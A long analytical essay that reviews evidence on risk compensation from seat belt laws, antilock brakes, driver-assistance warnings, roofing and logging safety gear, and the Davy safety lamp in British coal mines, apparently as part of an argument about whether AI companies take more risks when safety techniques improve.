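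Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced the main results and added 22 more years of data, during which 21 states switched to the stricter law. They found that strict laws reduced deaths inside vehicles by 5–9%. Death rates showed no unusual trend before a strict law and then dropped in the year it took effect. The weaker laws had smaller effects, which varied with the statistical method.

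With data from a longer period, the puzzling rise in deaths outside the car was no longer statistically significant. Most of the other estimates for people outside the car were also close to zero. However, three of the four versions that gave more weight to states with more people showed more deaths outside the car after a state switched to a strict law. This result appears in a footnote, but it deserves more attention because most people live in the larger states.

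A 1991 study by William Evans and John Graham, which Vrolix summarises, did find harm to other road users. After belt laws, deaths inside cars fell by about 8%, but in states with the weaker laws, deaths rose by 8.7% among pedestrians and 14.3% among cyclists. Still, with 35,000 deaths a year inside vehicles and 5,000 outside, an 8% fall saves about 2,800 people, while an 8.7% rise adds about 435 deaths. The extra deaths would cancel about 16% of the lives saved. Evans and Graham rejected risk homeostasis based on their results.

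### John Adams and the British law

The strongest opposition to belt laws came from the geographer John Adams of University College London. In 1981, while the British government was considering a law, he compared places with and without belt laws and found no convincing evidence that the laws reduced deaths and injuries. He also suggested that they shifted some of the harm from drivers to pedestrians and other road users. The Isles report, written the same year, compared eight European countries that had belt laws with Britain and Italy. It predicted that compulsory belts would increase pedestrian injuries by 11%.

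Britain's seat belt law took effect on January 31, 1983. At Parliament's request, the statisticians Andrew Harvey and James Durbin analysed monthly casualties from 1969 to 1984. Vrolix reports that casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. Harvey and Durbin didn't rule out risk compensation, but thought other factors might also have been involved.

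Adams replied that nobody could confidently credit belts with the fall, because the government had introduced breath tests for drunk driving at the same time. That is a fair objection to the figure for drivers. But drunk drivers also kill pedestrians, so breath tests should have reduced pedestrian deaths too. Those deaths rose instead, which if anything supports his claim that belts shifted the harm.

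Adams tried to settle the matter by comparing vehicles that the seat belt law covered with vehicles that it didn't. Both used the same roads in the same months, so a general change in traffic should have affected them alike. He found that the covered vehicles accounted for a larger share of the crashes that hurt pedestrians and cyclists than they had before the law.

Shannon and Szatmari repeated his analysis in 1994. Adjusting for road type and the victim's age made no difference, but adjusting for how far each kind of vehicle travelled removed part of the increase. Dulisse re-examined both studies in 1997 and thought that irrelevant data had made the effect look too small. He estimated that the law had increased injuries to pedestrians and cyclists by 7–13%.

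The British evidence gives some support to Adams's claim about pedestrians, but much less to his claim that belt laws don't save lives. For a 7.8% rise among pedestrians to cancel a 23% fall among drivers, pedestrians would have to start out with about three times as many casualties. The American studies also partly counter his point about breath tests. States passed their belt laws in different years, so a nationwide campaign against drunk driving couldn't explain why deaths fell in each state when its own law took effect.

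His argument about fairness holds even if belts save many more people than they kill. A driver who speeds up after buckling a belt gets protection and a shorter journey, while pedestrians face more danger and get no benefit. An offset rate for all road users combined doesn't show who bears the remaining risk.

### How large the offset could be

Cohen and Einav estimated that raising seat belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the federal government expected 5,536. Their estimates are 46–73% lower, but treating that gap as an offset rate would be a mistake if the government's figure was too high. Cohen and Einav think it was, because the government inferred belt use from people in fatal crashes instead of observing ordinary traffic.

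Their figures for deaths outside the car provide another check. The best estimate is that these deaths fell slightly as belt use rose, which would mean no offset. But the margin of error is wide, and a 10% increase in belt use could have changed these deaths by anywhere from about −2.8% to +2.0%. At the top of that range, about 100 more people would die outside cars each year and about 465 fewer inside them, so the extra deaths would offset about a fifth of the lives saved.

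Even that estimate could be too low, since a driver who endangers pedestrians is usually in more danger too. Suppose riskier driving also raised deaths inside cars by 2%. Belts would then have saved about 1,150 people if nobody had changed their driving, compared with a net saving of about 365, so the offset rate would be 68%. This is close to the worst case consistent with the statistics. It assumes that the effect on pedestrians is at the very top of its range, and Lund and Zador found no sign of such a change in driving in Newfoundland.

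Riskier driving is therefore very unlikely to offset the full benefit of seat belts. The better studies are consistent with no offset, though one of 10% or 20% is also plausible. A larger partial offset is possible, but nobody has produced good enough evidence for one.

### Why belts are a weak test of the AI claim

Finding that riskier driving offsets little of the safety gained from seat belts is only slightly reassuring about AI companies. Elvik's list suggests that belts are among the safety measures least likely to cause risk compensation. A belted driver who wants to go faster has to give up some of the added safety, whereas RLHF makes a model more useful straight away.

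Drivers also get little reminder that a belt is protecting them. Lund and O'Neil argued in 1986 that people change their driving mainly when they get direct feedback, as they do from better brakes. A belt feels much the same on a safe journey as on a dangerous one, and a regular wearer soon stops noticing it. Hedlund's rule of thumb is that people are unlikely to compensate for a safety measure they don't easily notice. An AI company, by contrast, measures how often its models misbehave before releasing them, so it will almost certainly notice a large improvement.

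Airbags are a possible exception to this rule, because they are even easier to forget than belts. Vrolix describes research by Peterson, Hoffer and Millner, who compared insurance claims for car models before and after airbags became standard. Relative to other cars, injury claims rose in two of the four years studied and didn't change in the other two. In Virginia in 1993, drivers of cars with airbags also started an unusually large share of the fatal crashes involving those cars. The researchers concluded that airbags made people drive more aggressively. However, an airbag can injure the person it protects, which would raise claims without any change in driving. People who bought the first cars with airbags may also have differed from other drivers.

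A driver wearing a seat belt, like a NASCAR driver in a neck restraint, still has good reasons to avoid a crash, such as the cost of repairs and the risk of killing somebody. A company has less reason for caution once its accidents become rarer.

Finally, belt laws had their largest effect on people who hadn't worn a belt when it was optional. Many of them may have worried so little about crashing that they were already driving as fast as they wanted. In Trammell's terms, they would have been at their performance ceiling, unlike a company that has delayed a powerful model because of the danger.

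## Antilock brakes, which protect and improve performance

Antilock brakes (ABS) are more like a dual-benefit technique than seat belts are, because a driver can use them either to stop more safely or to drive faster and brake later.

### How the brakes work

Drivers who brake in a panic often press so hard that the wheels lock, or stop turning, and the car slides. The car can spin if the rear wheels lock, and it goes straight ahead however far the driver turns the steering wheel if the front wheels lock. An antilock braking system (ABS) detects that a wheel is about to lock and rapidly releases and reapplies the brake, which keeps the wheels rolling and lets the driver steer while braking.

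A rolling wheel usually grips better than a sliding one. *Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Antilock Brake Systems for Passenger Cars* (Kahane, 1994) describes NHTSA track tests in which ABS shortened stopping distances a lot on wet surfaces and only slightly on dry ones, but lengthened them considerably on gravel.

To see how a driver could turn better brakes into speed, take the formula for the distance a car travels once the brakes are on:

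braking distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

Suppose ABS increases deceleration on a wet road by 20%. The driver can then go 9.5% faster and still brake to a stop in the same distance. But the faster car has 20% more energy, so if it hits something, the crash will be worse. It also travels further before the driver reacts, and ABS doesn't shorten that distance.

Leonard Evans, whose experiment at a crossing gave an offset rate of 74%, was working for General Motors when he studied ABS. *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* compares a device whose only benefit is safety with a ten-dollar bookshop voucher, and a device that drivers can use in several ways with ten dollars in cash. The cash is worth more because its owner can spend it on books or anything else. Evans admitted that he drove faster himself because he had ABS, for example through slush on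 a narrow road with oncoming traffic on one side and a deep ditch on the other.

Evans had also heard drivers say they would have stayed home without ABS. He counted the extra trips as a benefit, although they also give drivers more chances to crash.

Gibson and Crooks predicted this sort of response in 1938, long before ABS. They wrote that better brakes would not make driving any safer, because drivers would learn the new stopping distance and keep the same relative margin. A driver who used to leave twice the stopping distance would leave twice the new, shorter distance. Evans thought later research had shown that brakes can affect the crash rate, but had also confirmed that drivers respond to changes they can feel.

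### Taxi drivers in Munich and Oslo

The best experiment on ABS took place in Munich. Aschenbrenner, Biehl and Wurm tested risk homeostasis, which predicts that ABS will not reduce accidents in the long run. They randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with and without ABS, collected data on accidents from 1981 to 1983, and studied how the drivers drove in 1985 and 1986. Random assignment rules out the possibility that different kinds of people chose cars with and without ABS.

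Later accounts of the result differ. Pfafferott, in *Behavioural Adaptation to Vehicle Design*, says the drivers with ABS had "rather more" accidents over the same mileage, while Evans says there was no overall difference in crash rates. Both could be right if the drivers with ABS had slightly more accidents, but not enough to rule out chance.

Either way, the brakes did not produce the reduction engineers expected. An earlier analysis of German crashes had predicted that fitting ABS to every car would cut severe crashes by 10–15%. If that prediction applied to the taxis, an unchanged crash rate would mean an offset rate of 100%. However, Evans reports that the two groups had different types of crashes, and that the ones ABS seemed to cause were less severe than the ones it prevented. Total harm therefore probably fell, which would put the offset below 100%.

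The researchers identified six ways drivers might have offset the safety gain, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how much ABS would help in certain conditions. Taxi drivers also have an unusually good reason to hurry, because a shorter trip leaves more time for the next fare, so ordinary drivers might compensate less.

For *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997), Sagberg, Fosser and Sætermo studied 213 taxis on their way to Oslo airport. They filmed the traffic without the drivers' knowledge and measured speeds, lane changes and following distances. At the airport, they asked the drivers about themselves and their cars.

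Taxis with ABS followed the vehicle in front significantly more closely than taxis without it. They went no faster, but traffic was dense, so drivers may not have been able to choose their speed. Drivers with ABS also changed lanes less often and were less likely to wear a seat belt. Because the taxis were not assigned at random, the drivers' backgrounds or other features of their cars may explain any of these differences, including the closer following.

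### Preventing crashes or reducing injuries

Sagberg and colleagues expected drivers to compensate more for ABS, which prevents accidents, than for airbags, which only reduce injuries. They thought the distances drivers kept from the car ahead supported this distinction, which also appears in Elvik's list.

An OECD expert group had reached a similar view in 1990. In its summary, which Pfafferott reproduces, the group rated driver adaptation to ABS as "proven" but the safety benefit of ABS as "not proven". It gave seat belts the opposite ratings.

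A driver with an airbag, like one with a seat belt, still has to pay for repairs after a crash and gets no feedback from the device on an ordinary journey. ABS both prevents crashes and gives feedback, so comparing it with airbags can't show which difference matters more.

The evidence on airbags is mixed. Peterson and colleagues concluded that airbags made people drive more aggressively, but the economists Harless and Hoffer attributed the apparent effect to differences in who drove cars with airbags, according to Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*

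In a 2006 study of both devices, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering used data on individual drivers in Washington State. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to have airbags and ABS, but neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries. The researchers suggested that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips. If so, they offset the benefit of airbags as well as ABS, which doesn't fit the Norwegian hypothesis. But the lack of a significant effect is weak evidence that drivers sped up, because the devices may have worked less well than expected or the data may have been too limited to reveal a benefit.

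### More cars ran off the road

American carmakers made ABS standard on many models around 1990. Kahane compared each model's first two years with ABS to its last two years without it, using police reports from Florida, Pennsylvania and Missouri and national records of fatal crashes. The figures below show how ABS changed the risk of each type of crash.

| Type of crash | Nonfatal crashes | Fatal crashes |
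|---|---|---|
| With other vehicles on wet roads | −14% | −24% |
| Running off the road | +19% | +28% |
| Rolling over or hitting a fixed object side-on (included in the row above) | +28% | +40% |

Fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists also fell by 27%. On dry roads, ABS had little effect on crashes between vehicles. The extra crashes off the road roughly cancelled the reductions, so the net effect on both fatal crashes and all crashes was close to zero.

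Evans found a similar pattern in seven General Motors models that got ABS in 1992. He compared the 1992 cars with the 1991 versions. Newer cars crash differently anyway, so he corrected for how much the crash pattern changed between the same two years in other models. After the correction, ABS was associated with a 10% lower risk of crashing on wet roads, relative to dry ones, and a 39% higher risk of rolling over, relative to other crashes. The rollover estimate has a wide margin of error, but Kahane's figures also show a large increase.

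On wet roads, cars with ABS were about 32% less likely to run into the vehicle ahead and about 30% more likely to be hit from behind. The increase in rear impacts doesn't require any change in the driver's behaviour, because a car that stops in a shorter distance is harder for a car with worse brakes to avoid. It reduces the safety gain, but not through risk compensation, and it should fade as the cars behind get ABS too.

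Pedestrians seem to have benefited from ABS, whereas some British evidence suggested that seat belts had put pedestrians in more danger. One study that Evans cites found that ABS increased the risk of death for people inside the car and reduced it for everybody else. If drivers with ABS did become more reckless, the brakes protected other road users more than the recklessness endangered them, which Peltzman's theory allows for.

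NHTSA later found that the increase in crashes off the road had shrunk or disappeared. *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2001) summarises two updates by Ellen Hertz and others. In the second, published in 2000, ABS seemed to reduce rollovers and crashes off the road overall, although it was still associated with more side impacts. Among fatal crashes, the only significant increase left was in rollovers of light trucks and vans.

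The agency's long-term estimates, published in 2009 and based on crashes from 1995 to 2007, were less favourable. Cars with ABS had 9% more fatal run-off-road crashes, but 13% fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and 12% fewer fatal collisions with other vehicles on wet roads. The net effect on fatal crashes was still close to zero, though cars with ABS had about 6% fewer nonfatal crashes.

### Why they ran off the road

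Risk compensation is one possible explanation. Drivers who trust their brakes may take curves faster or change lanes more aggressively, and ABS can't help a car that skids because it entered a curve too fast.

A test-track study by Smiley and Rochford, described by Mazzae and colleagues, provides some evidence for this. The study gave 40 drivers a car with ABS and explained its benefits, while another 40 drove with ordinary brakes. Half of each group also practised emergency braking for 30 minutes. The drivers who had practised with ABS went faster than those with ordinary brakes, on both wet and dry roads. Those who had only heard the explanation did not go significantly faster. This suggests that drivers may have to feel what the brakes can do before they speed up, though people who have just practised emergency stops for half an hour are not typical drivers.

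Evans asked a few hundred colleagues, acquaintances and members of his audiences whether ABS had changed their driving. Many said they sometimes drove faster because of it, and nobody was confident that they had ever driven slower. He argued that average speeds must therefore have risen. This follows if people reported their behaviour accurately, but the increase may have been too small to matter.

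Evans also looked at traffic convictions in Oregon. Owners of the General Motors models with ABS had 1.60 speeding convictions for each conviction unrelated to speed, compared with 1.36 for owners of the same models without it. That is 18% higher, but he urged "the utmost caution". The cars with ABS were a year newer, and some owners may have been driving other cars when the police stopped them.

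Another explanation is that drivers misused the brakes. Many had learned to pump the pedal on slippery roads, which keeps ABS from working properly. The pedal can also vibrate noisily when ABS activates, and startled drivers may take their foot off it. In an NHTSA telephone survey, many drivers misinterpreted these signals, and 18% didn't know whether their car had ABS. Misuse could explain why the benefits were smaller than expected, but it is harder to see why pumping the pedal would increase rollovers so much while crashes on wet roads fell.

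Harless and Hoffer asked whether drinking drivers accounted for the extra deaths. Drunk drivers might be especially likely to mishandle the brakes in an emergency, so they could crash more often with ABS even if sober drivers used it well.

Drivers may also have steered too much. In an emergency, people tend to brake hard and then turn the wheel sharply. With ordinary brakes, the front wheels have often locked by then, so the car slides straight on and hits whatever is in front. With ABS, the car still responds to the steering and may leave the road. In that case, drivers could have more run-off-road crashes without changing how they drive.

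NHTSA tested this by telling people it was studying normal driving, then pushing a Styrofoam car into their path after about 15 minutes. Many drivers braked and steered, and some steered too much, but few left the road. On wet pavement, ABS significantly reduced crashes. Steering results in a driving simulator were similar. The agency also tested nine vehicles on a range of surfaces and found no mechanical fault that would explain the crashes, although ABS lengthened stops on loose gravel by an average of 27%.

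The last explanation is that riskier drivers bought the early cars with ABS. This can't account for much of Kahane's result, because he compared the same models just before and after ABS became standard, and most buyers probably didn't choose a car for its brakes. It applies better to comparisons between different kinds of car. Pfafferott describes a German ranking of 70 vehicle types in which fast, sporty cars had a high share of accidents despite their good brakes and handling, but that may be because people who like driving fast choose sporty cars. In Washington State, by contrast, safety-conscious drivers tended to get ABS, which would make the brakes look safer than they were. In a British questionnaire study, TRL, a transport research laboratory, adjusted for drivers' age, sex, experience and mileage and still concluded that ABS had not fully achieved its potential to reduce accidents.

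None of these explanations fits all the evidence. Risk compensation doesn't easily explain why run-off-road crashes increased about equally on wet and dry roads. If drivers had been responding to what the brakes could actually do, they would have taken most of their extra risk on wet roads, where ABS helped most. But they may have misunderstood the brakes, since many thought the main purpose of ABS was to shorten stops.

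The increase in fatal run-off-road crashes shrank from 28% to 9% over time. Risk compensation alone would not explain this, since drivers should compensate more as they learn to trust the brakes. Misuse could, since drivers should learn not to pump the pedal as they get used to ABS. But the systems also changed during those years, which may account for some of the decline.

### Measuring speeds in Ohio

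NHTSA then studied whether people with ABS drove faster on ordinary roads. Mazzae and colleagues used a laser to measure the speeds of passing cars from bridges over four Ohio highways, and filmed the licence plates so they could look up whether each car had ABS. Of the 7,464 vehicles they recorded, those with ABS averaged 69.9 mph and the others averaged 69.5 mph.

The difference was not statistically significant in their analysis, which accounted for the site, the age of the car and whether the road was wet. They concluded that drivers were not adapting to ABS in the real world, and that adaptation therefore couldn't explain the extra crashes.

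The first part of that conclusion is too strong. With so many vehicles, a difference of 0.4 mph is more than three times its standard error, so chance would rarely produce it. The difference became insignificant only after the adjustments. Adjusting for age makes sense because newer cars went about 1 mph faster. But newer cars were also more likely to have ABS, so the adjustment makes a small effect of the brakes harder to detect.

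Mazzae and colleagues also say that brake type had no significant effect in any group of faster cars. But for cars going at least 66 mph, which were 82% of the total, they list a probability of only about 0.3% that chance would produce a difference as large as the one they saw. They don't appear to have adjusted for the age of the cars, so the brakes may not be the cause.

The second part holds up better, at least for highway speed. A 0.4 mph increase is about 0.6%. Even if run-off-road crashes rose with the tenth power of speed, they would increase by only about 6%, far less than the 19–28% Kahane found. A few drivers could still have sped up much more than the average.

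The more serious problem is the study's narrow scope. It recorded speed but not following distance, which was the one clear difference between the taxis in Oslo. It also covered only divided highways in daylight, usually when no rain was falling, and three of the four sites were straight. ABS makes little difference to a car cruising on a straight, dry road, so drivers there have little to respond to. The study would miss someone who takes wet bends faster on a country road, or who goes out in the snow, because the car has ABS. Mazzae and colleagues acknowledged most of these limits and added that only some people might be adapting, such as habitual risk-takers or drunk drivers.

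A follow-up study, *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2002), did measure following distance. The researchers lent identical cars to 12 long-distance commuters for two months. They left ABS working for one month and disabled it for the other by removing a fuse. They told the commuters that the study was a test of equipment for recording normal driving.

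The commuters drove at almost exactly the same speed in both months. They stayed an average of 1.52 seconds behind the vehicle in front with ABS and 1.39 seconds without it. This is the opposite of the Oslo result, but the difference was not significant. The distance sensors had failed in half of the cars, leaving only six people in this comparison. Even with six, the study found that younger drivers followed significantly more closely than older ones, at 1.21 seconds against 1.70, so it could detect a large effect but probably not a small one.

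The commuters may not have had much chance to adapt. The researchers never mentioned ABS when they described the study to them. The system activated only 17 times, mostly on bumps and rough surfaces, and only one activation resembled an emergency. A commuter could have driven for a month without learning what the brakes could do. The taxi drivers in Munich and Oslo spent all day on the road and had more reason to learn.

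These studies suggest that people who know they have ABS, and have felt it work, use some of the safety gain to brake later or follow more closely. How much they use is uncertain, and crash figures can't show it, because steering mistakes and misuse would also reduce the benefit. Even in Munich, where the crash rate didn't fall, the evidence doesn't show that risk-taking was the only reason.

### Systems that warn the driver

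Newer cars often have driver-assistance systems, which warn the driver of danger or brake automatically. Researchers have had to wait for enough cars to have these systems before studying their effects. UDV, the German insurers' accident research body, cites a survey showing that up to 28% of cars in Germany had active braking systems in 2023, and up to 54% in some of the more expensive classes.

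Vertlib and colleagues studied three warning systems in Israel. One warns drivers when they drift out of their lane, another when they get too close to the vehicle ahead, and the third when a pedestrian or cyclist is near. The researchers matched all speeding tickets police issued in 2018 with records of 2.6 million cars, grouped into 6,318 models.

Models with a warning system had about 11–14% more speeding tickets, depending on the system, after adjustment for the number of cars, distance travelled and car category. The researchers then used parking tickets to identify models whose drivers tended to break rules. In this analysis, the warning systems were associated with more speeding only among models with more parking tickets. For a model with the average number of parking tickets, 12, the increase in speeding was about 5%.

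That would fit the idea that people who already take risks are the ones who compensate. But the researchers counted parking tickets by model rather than by car, so a popular model can have many even if its drivers are careful. They adjusted for the number of cars, but that may not have removed the problem. They also had no information on individual drivers and did not adjust for the age of the cars. In Ohio, newer cars went faster whatever their brakes. If the same was true in Israel, warning systems could appear to cause speeding.

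Other studies that Vertlib and colleagues review have mixed results. A simulator study found riskier driving with driver assistance, while an analysis of ordinary driving found no change in hard braking. One simulation estimated that these systems might be almost 50% less effective than their ideal, but would still prevent 13–30% of crashes. That shortfall partly reflects technical limits and how many people have and use the systems, so it isn't an offset rate.

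Another of these studies found that older drivers with a collision-warning system spent many more hours on the road and drove longer distances than before. If they drove 30% further, their risk per kilometre would have to fall by about 23% to keep their total risk the same. They would also have benefited from the extra journeys, much like the drivers who told Evans they would have stayed at home without ABS.

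## Workplace safety gear and who decides how it is used

A roofer may choose how close to the edge to stand, but the employer usually chooses the roof, the pace and the equipment. Either can take more risk once the job becomes safer.

### Roofing in virtual reality

The civil engineers Sogand Hasanzadeh and Jesus de la Garza and the psychologist Scott Geller tested what workers do when the choice is theirs. According to Purdue University, where Hasanzadeh now works, they recruited 33 students with at least a year's experience in construction and taught them to lay roof shingles. The students then worked on a real piece of roof, sloped at 27 degrees, on a laboratory floor. Projected images of a suburban street, wind and sound made it feel as if the roof were 20 feet up.

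The students did the job at three levels of protection, in random order. At the lowest level, they had only a hard hat, gloves and knee pads. The second level added a fall-arrest system, which is a harness and rope that catch a worker who falls. The third added a guardrail on the roof. Sensors on the students' heads and ankles tracked where they went.

*The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave* reports that students with more protection stepped closer to the edge, leaned over it and spent more time where they could fall. Their risk-taking rose by as much as 55%. Hasanzadeh's dissertation, *Worker's Behavioral Adaptation to Safety Interventions and Technologies* (2020), adds that these students had more near misses, and that the change was greater with the guardrail. This fits Elvik's view that people compensate more for devices that prevent accidents. But the students behind the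 guardrail were also wearing the harness, so they may simply have been responding to the extra protection.

The researchers measured movement in a setting where nobody could get hurt, so the 55% is not an offset rate. Suppose a harness prevents 80% of serious injuries from falls, and workers who wear one fall 55% more often. Their risk is then 0.2 × 1.55, or 31% of what it was. The harness cuts the risk by 69% instead of 80%, so the offset rate is about 14%. A 55% rise in falls would cancel the whole gain only if the harness prevented no more than about 35% of injuries. This example probably exaggerates the problem, since people who lean out from behind a guardrail don't always fall.

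The dissertation nevertheless concludes that risk compensation can negate the safety benefit, and de la Garza told Purdue's interviewer that people return to a level of risk they find comfortable. That claim is risk homeostasis, which the experiment can't establish. Geller is more cautious in a column for the trade magazine ISHN. He remembers throwing himself at other players in high school football because he wore a helmet and shoulder pads, but points out that players in full gear still get hurt far less than they would without it.

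The students were not at a real height, which may have made them bolder at every level of protection. Each student also experienced all three levels, which made the differences easy to notice. In the go-kart study by Streff and Geller, drivers who wore a belt throughout went no faster than drivers who never wore one, and only those who switched to a belt partway through sped up. A roofer who has worn a harness every day for years may be more like the drivers who wore a belt throughout.

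The laboratory also had no foreman or deadline. Hasanzadeh planned further studies of how time pressure and productivity demands affect risk-taking. Those studies would be closer to conditions on a building site.

### What roofers and loggers report

*Risk-compensation behaviors on construction sites* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 88 working roof tilers in New South Wales, Australia. Tilers' tendency to compensate varied with their experience, education and past accidents or other bad experiences with safety. These factors seemed to influence compensation through psychological traits such as optimism, worry, habit and the belief that one controls what happens. The study concluded that overconfident workers may be more likely to compensate.

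A survey like this can identify the kind of worker who admits to relaxing when protected, which might help an employer decide whom to train, but it can't show how much the tilers' behaviour changed or whether any of them fell. Workers may not notice they have moved a foot closer to the edge, and those who do may not want to admit it. The roofing study, *How May Risk Tolerance, Cognitive Appraisal, and Outcome Expectancy Motivate Risk-Taking Behavior* (2020), watched people instead and found a similar result. Participants with a higher tolerance for risk took more risks even with full protection.

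Research on loggers provides more evidence about accidents. *The protective influence of logger's safety equipment* (1983) describes a postal survey of 1,200 loggers, in which 27% of chainsaw operators reported that their gear had prevented a harmful contact in a near-accident during the previous year. The gear prevented many injuries, but the figure, like NHTSA's estimate of lives saved, would include near-accidents that happened only because the logger felt protected.

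Loggers have little to gain by compensating for safety gear with riskier work. Klen and Louhevaara (1978), in *The additional physical strain caused by safety equipment in logging work*, tested the gear on a treadmill and found that it raised physical strain, judged by heart rate, by 3–11%. The gear can weigh about 3 kg more than ordinary work clothes. A logger might take more risks while wearing it, but the gear itself makes the job slower and more tiring.

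Geller and his co-authors also describe cases in which people became more careful. Delivery drivers at one pizza shop helped set a goal of stopping completely at 80% or more of intersections, while managers at another shop imposed the same goal. Both groups met it, but only the drivers who had helped set the goal also started using their turn signals and seat belts more. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, people who wore masks outdoors without having to also kept further away from others. The researchers think people compensate less when they feel they chose a precaution themselves. That may be right, but cautious people are also more likely to choose to wear a mask, and the two shops may have differed in other ways.

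If they are right, workers should compensate more for gear that an employer forces on them. But the employer also affects the risk in other ways. Postolache (2025) argues that forestry accidents come from a combination of terrain, weather, poor equipment and workers' behaviour, rather than human error alone. A manager who sends a crew onto a steeper slope because it now has better gear has taken more risk, even if every logger works as carefully as before.

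### The miner's safety lamp

The best-known example of an employer doing this comes from British coal mining. Miners worked by candlelight, and a candle could ignite firedamp, the methane that seeps out of coal. In 1812 an explosion at Felling colliery in north-east England killed 92 men and boys. Three years later, the chemist Humphry Davy discovered that a flame inside a cylinder of fine wire gauze didn't ignite the gas outside. The first successful test of his safety lamp in a mine was in January 1816 (James, 2015, *Safety Underground*). The engineer George Stephenson developed another safety lamp at about the same time.

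Davy's lamp was a dual-benefit technique. Before it, miners in gassy places used a steel mill, a small hand-turned wheel that ran against flints to make a stream of sparks. The mill gave very little light, needed two people taking turns, and could still set off an explosion. The new lamp cost five or six shillings and worked where a candle would have been deadly.

In 1829 a committee of the House of Lords asked John Buddle, a leading colliery manager in the region, whether the lamp had reduced accidents. In *Evidence of J. Buddle before the Select Committee*, he replied that he thought it had, but that the loss of life over the past 34 years had stayed "nearly about the same". He attributed this to owners working dangerous mines that they couldn't have worked without the lamp. They had also reopened old collieries, which produced some of the best coal.

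### Did fewer miners die?

In 1835, another parliamentary committee tried to count the deaths. According to Boyd's *Coal Mines Inspection* (1879), it counted 447 in the 18 years before the lamp and 538 in the 18 years after, a rise of 20%.

These figures are unreliable. The committee admitted that many counties had sent it none. Holmes, in *A treatise on the coal mines of Durham and Northumberland*, quotes a geologist who had heard of 600 deaths in two years on the Tyne and Wear, more than the committee counted for the 18 years before the lamp. Boyd says that colliery owners had always stifled inquiries into accidents, and that coroners began to hold regular inquests only from about 1814. Better records could therefore explain part of the increase.

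Coal output was also growing. James reports that deaths per million tons in the north-east rose steeply until 1815 and then fell just as steeply. The historian P. E. H. Hair estimates that deaths per worker there were also lower in 1842 than in 1813, largely because mines controlled gas better. So mining became safer per ton of coal and per miner, even though the total number of deaths did not fall.

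How much of the gain was lost depends on what would have happened to output without the lamp. Clark and Jacks report in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1740-1869* that annual output grew 12-fold between the 1740s and the 1860s, which at a steady rate would be about 45% every 18 years. Suppose, using an invented figure, that the lamp would have halved deaths if miners had kept working in the same places. The committee's counts then lead to two very different estimates of how much of the gain was lost.

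| If, without the lamp, output had | Deaths expected without the lamp | Deaths recorded with it | Offset rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed level | 447 | 538 | 141% |
| Grown by 45%, with the same deaths per ton | 649 | 538 | 66% |

Buddle's evidence supports something closer to the first row, since he believed that many of the new mines would not have existed without the lamp. Clark and Jacks would favour the second. They argue that output grew because of rising population and incomes, better transport, lower taxes and the demand for iron, and that mining technology contributed little. If so, many of the extra deaths resulted from Britain's growing demand for coal, which is not risk compensation.

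### Why the explosions continued

Mine explosions were already becoming more common before anyone had a safety lamp. The Pitt Rivers Museum attributes this to steam engines, which pumped out water and hauled up coal from deeper levels, where there was more firedamp. Even without the lamp, some owners would presumably have kept going deeper, using steel mills and candles for light.

But at least one disaster fits Buddle's explanation closely. In 1835 an explosion killed 102 men and boys at Wallsend, in a seam that the owners could work only with the Davy lamp. Buddle told the inquest that the seam was dangerous, and an explosion at the colliery had already killed 52 people in 1821. The coroner told the jurors that it was not their business to decide whether the owners should have kept working the seam.

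Owners also seem to have relied on the lamp when they should have improved the ventilation. After an explosion in 1839, a citizens' group in South Shields spent three years investigating mine accidents. The Spectator's *Report of the South Shields Committee on Accidents in Coal-Mines* (1843) quotes their conclusion that mines had relied on lamps "beyond all reasonable bounds" and comparatively neglected ventilation, which mattered far more. In one colliery, a single shaft less than 14 feet across ventilated at least 70 miles of passages.

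The reason was largely money. Buddle said that sinking a pit, with its machinery, could cost more than £30,000, enough to buy about 100,000 lamps. The South Shields group thought he had greatly exaggerated the cost of extra shafts in his evidence to the 1835 committee. Ventilation did increase, though. According to Boyd, Buddle's standard in 1813 was at most about 7,000 cubic feet of air a minute, but by 1829 he thought one of his collieries needed 18,000. The mines had also grown, so the air may have been no better.

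People took extra risks partly because they thought Davy's lamp protected them more than it did. The lamp worked well in still air, but a draught could blow the flame through the gauze. The 1835 committee tested every lamp it could find and produced explosions inside all but one. That one went out so easily that no mine in the north had adopted it five years later. Davy had known about the danger from draughts, but one witness with long experience of mines told Parliament that he had never heard of it until Buddle mentioned it.

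The lamp could also cause accidents even if nobody took more risks. The Engineer's *May 1866 lighting the way for mine safety* describes the lamp's light as so poor that many miners probably died as an indirect result.

Scientific American's *English Mine Explosions*, a nineteenth-century article, blamed miners' ignorance and carelessness for the rise in explosions after the safety lamp was introduced. Miners did sometimes use naked lights where they shouldn't have. But the South Shields group had watched them at work and found them careful almost everywhere, because they knew that one mistake could kill them. The group blamed the ventilation system, which the owners controlled.

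Mining did become much safer later in the century. In *Small-scale technologies and European coal mine safety, 1850–1900*, Murray and Silvestre (2015) credit a series of modest inventions, especially better lamps and mechanical fans. Draughts from the fans put out the old lamps, so engineers designed new ones that stayed lit in moving air. European coal output grew sevenfold over those 50 years, while a miner's risk of dying in an accident fell by 50–75% in every major coal-producing country except Prussia.

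The two ways of counting gave very different results in France. In 1885, accidents killed 169 French coal miners, 42 of them in firedamp explosions. By the turn of the century, firedamp deaths had fallen by three-quarters and each miner's risk of dying in an accident had fallen by about 40%. But there were two-thirds more miners, so about as many died each year as before, while coal output had nearly doubled.

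### When the employer compensates

In the roofing experiment, the same person felt safer and leaned over the edge, which is individual compensation. Compensation in the mines was organisational, because owners opened gassier seams and miners worked in them. This can happen even if the people in danger feel no safer. A miner in the Wallsend seam may have been just as careful as his father had been in a shallower pit, and more frightened.

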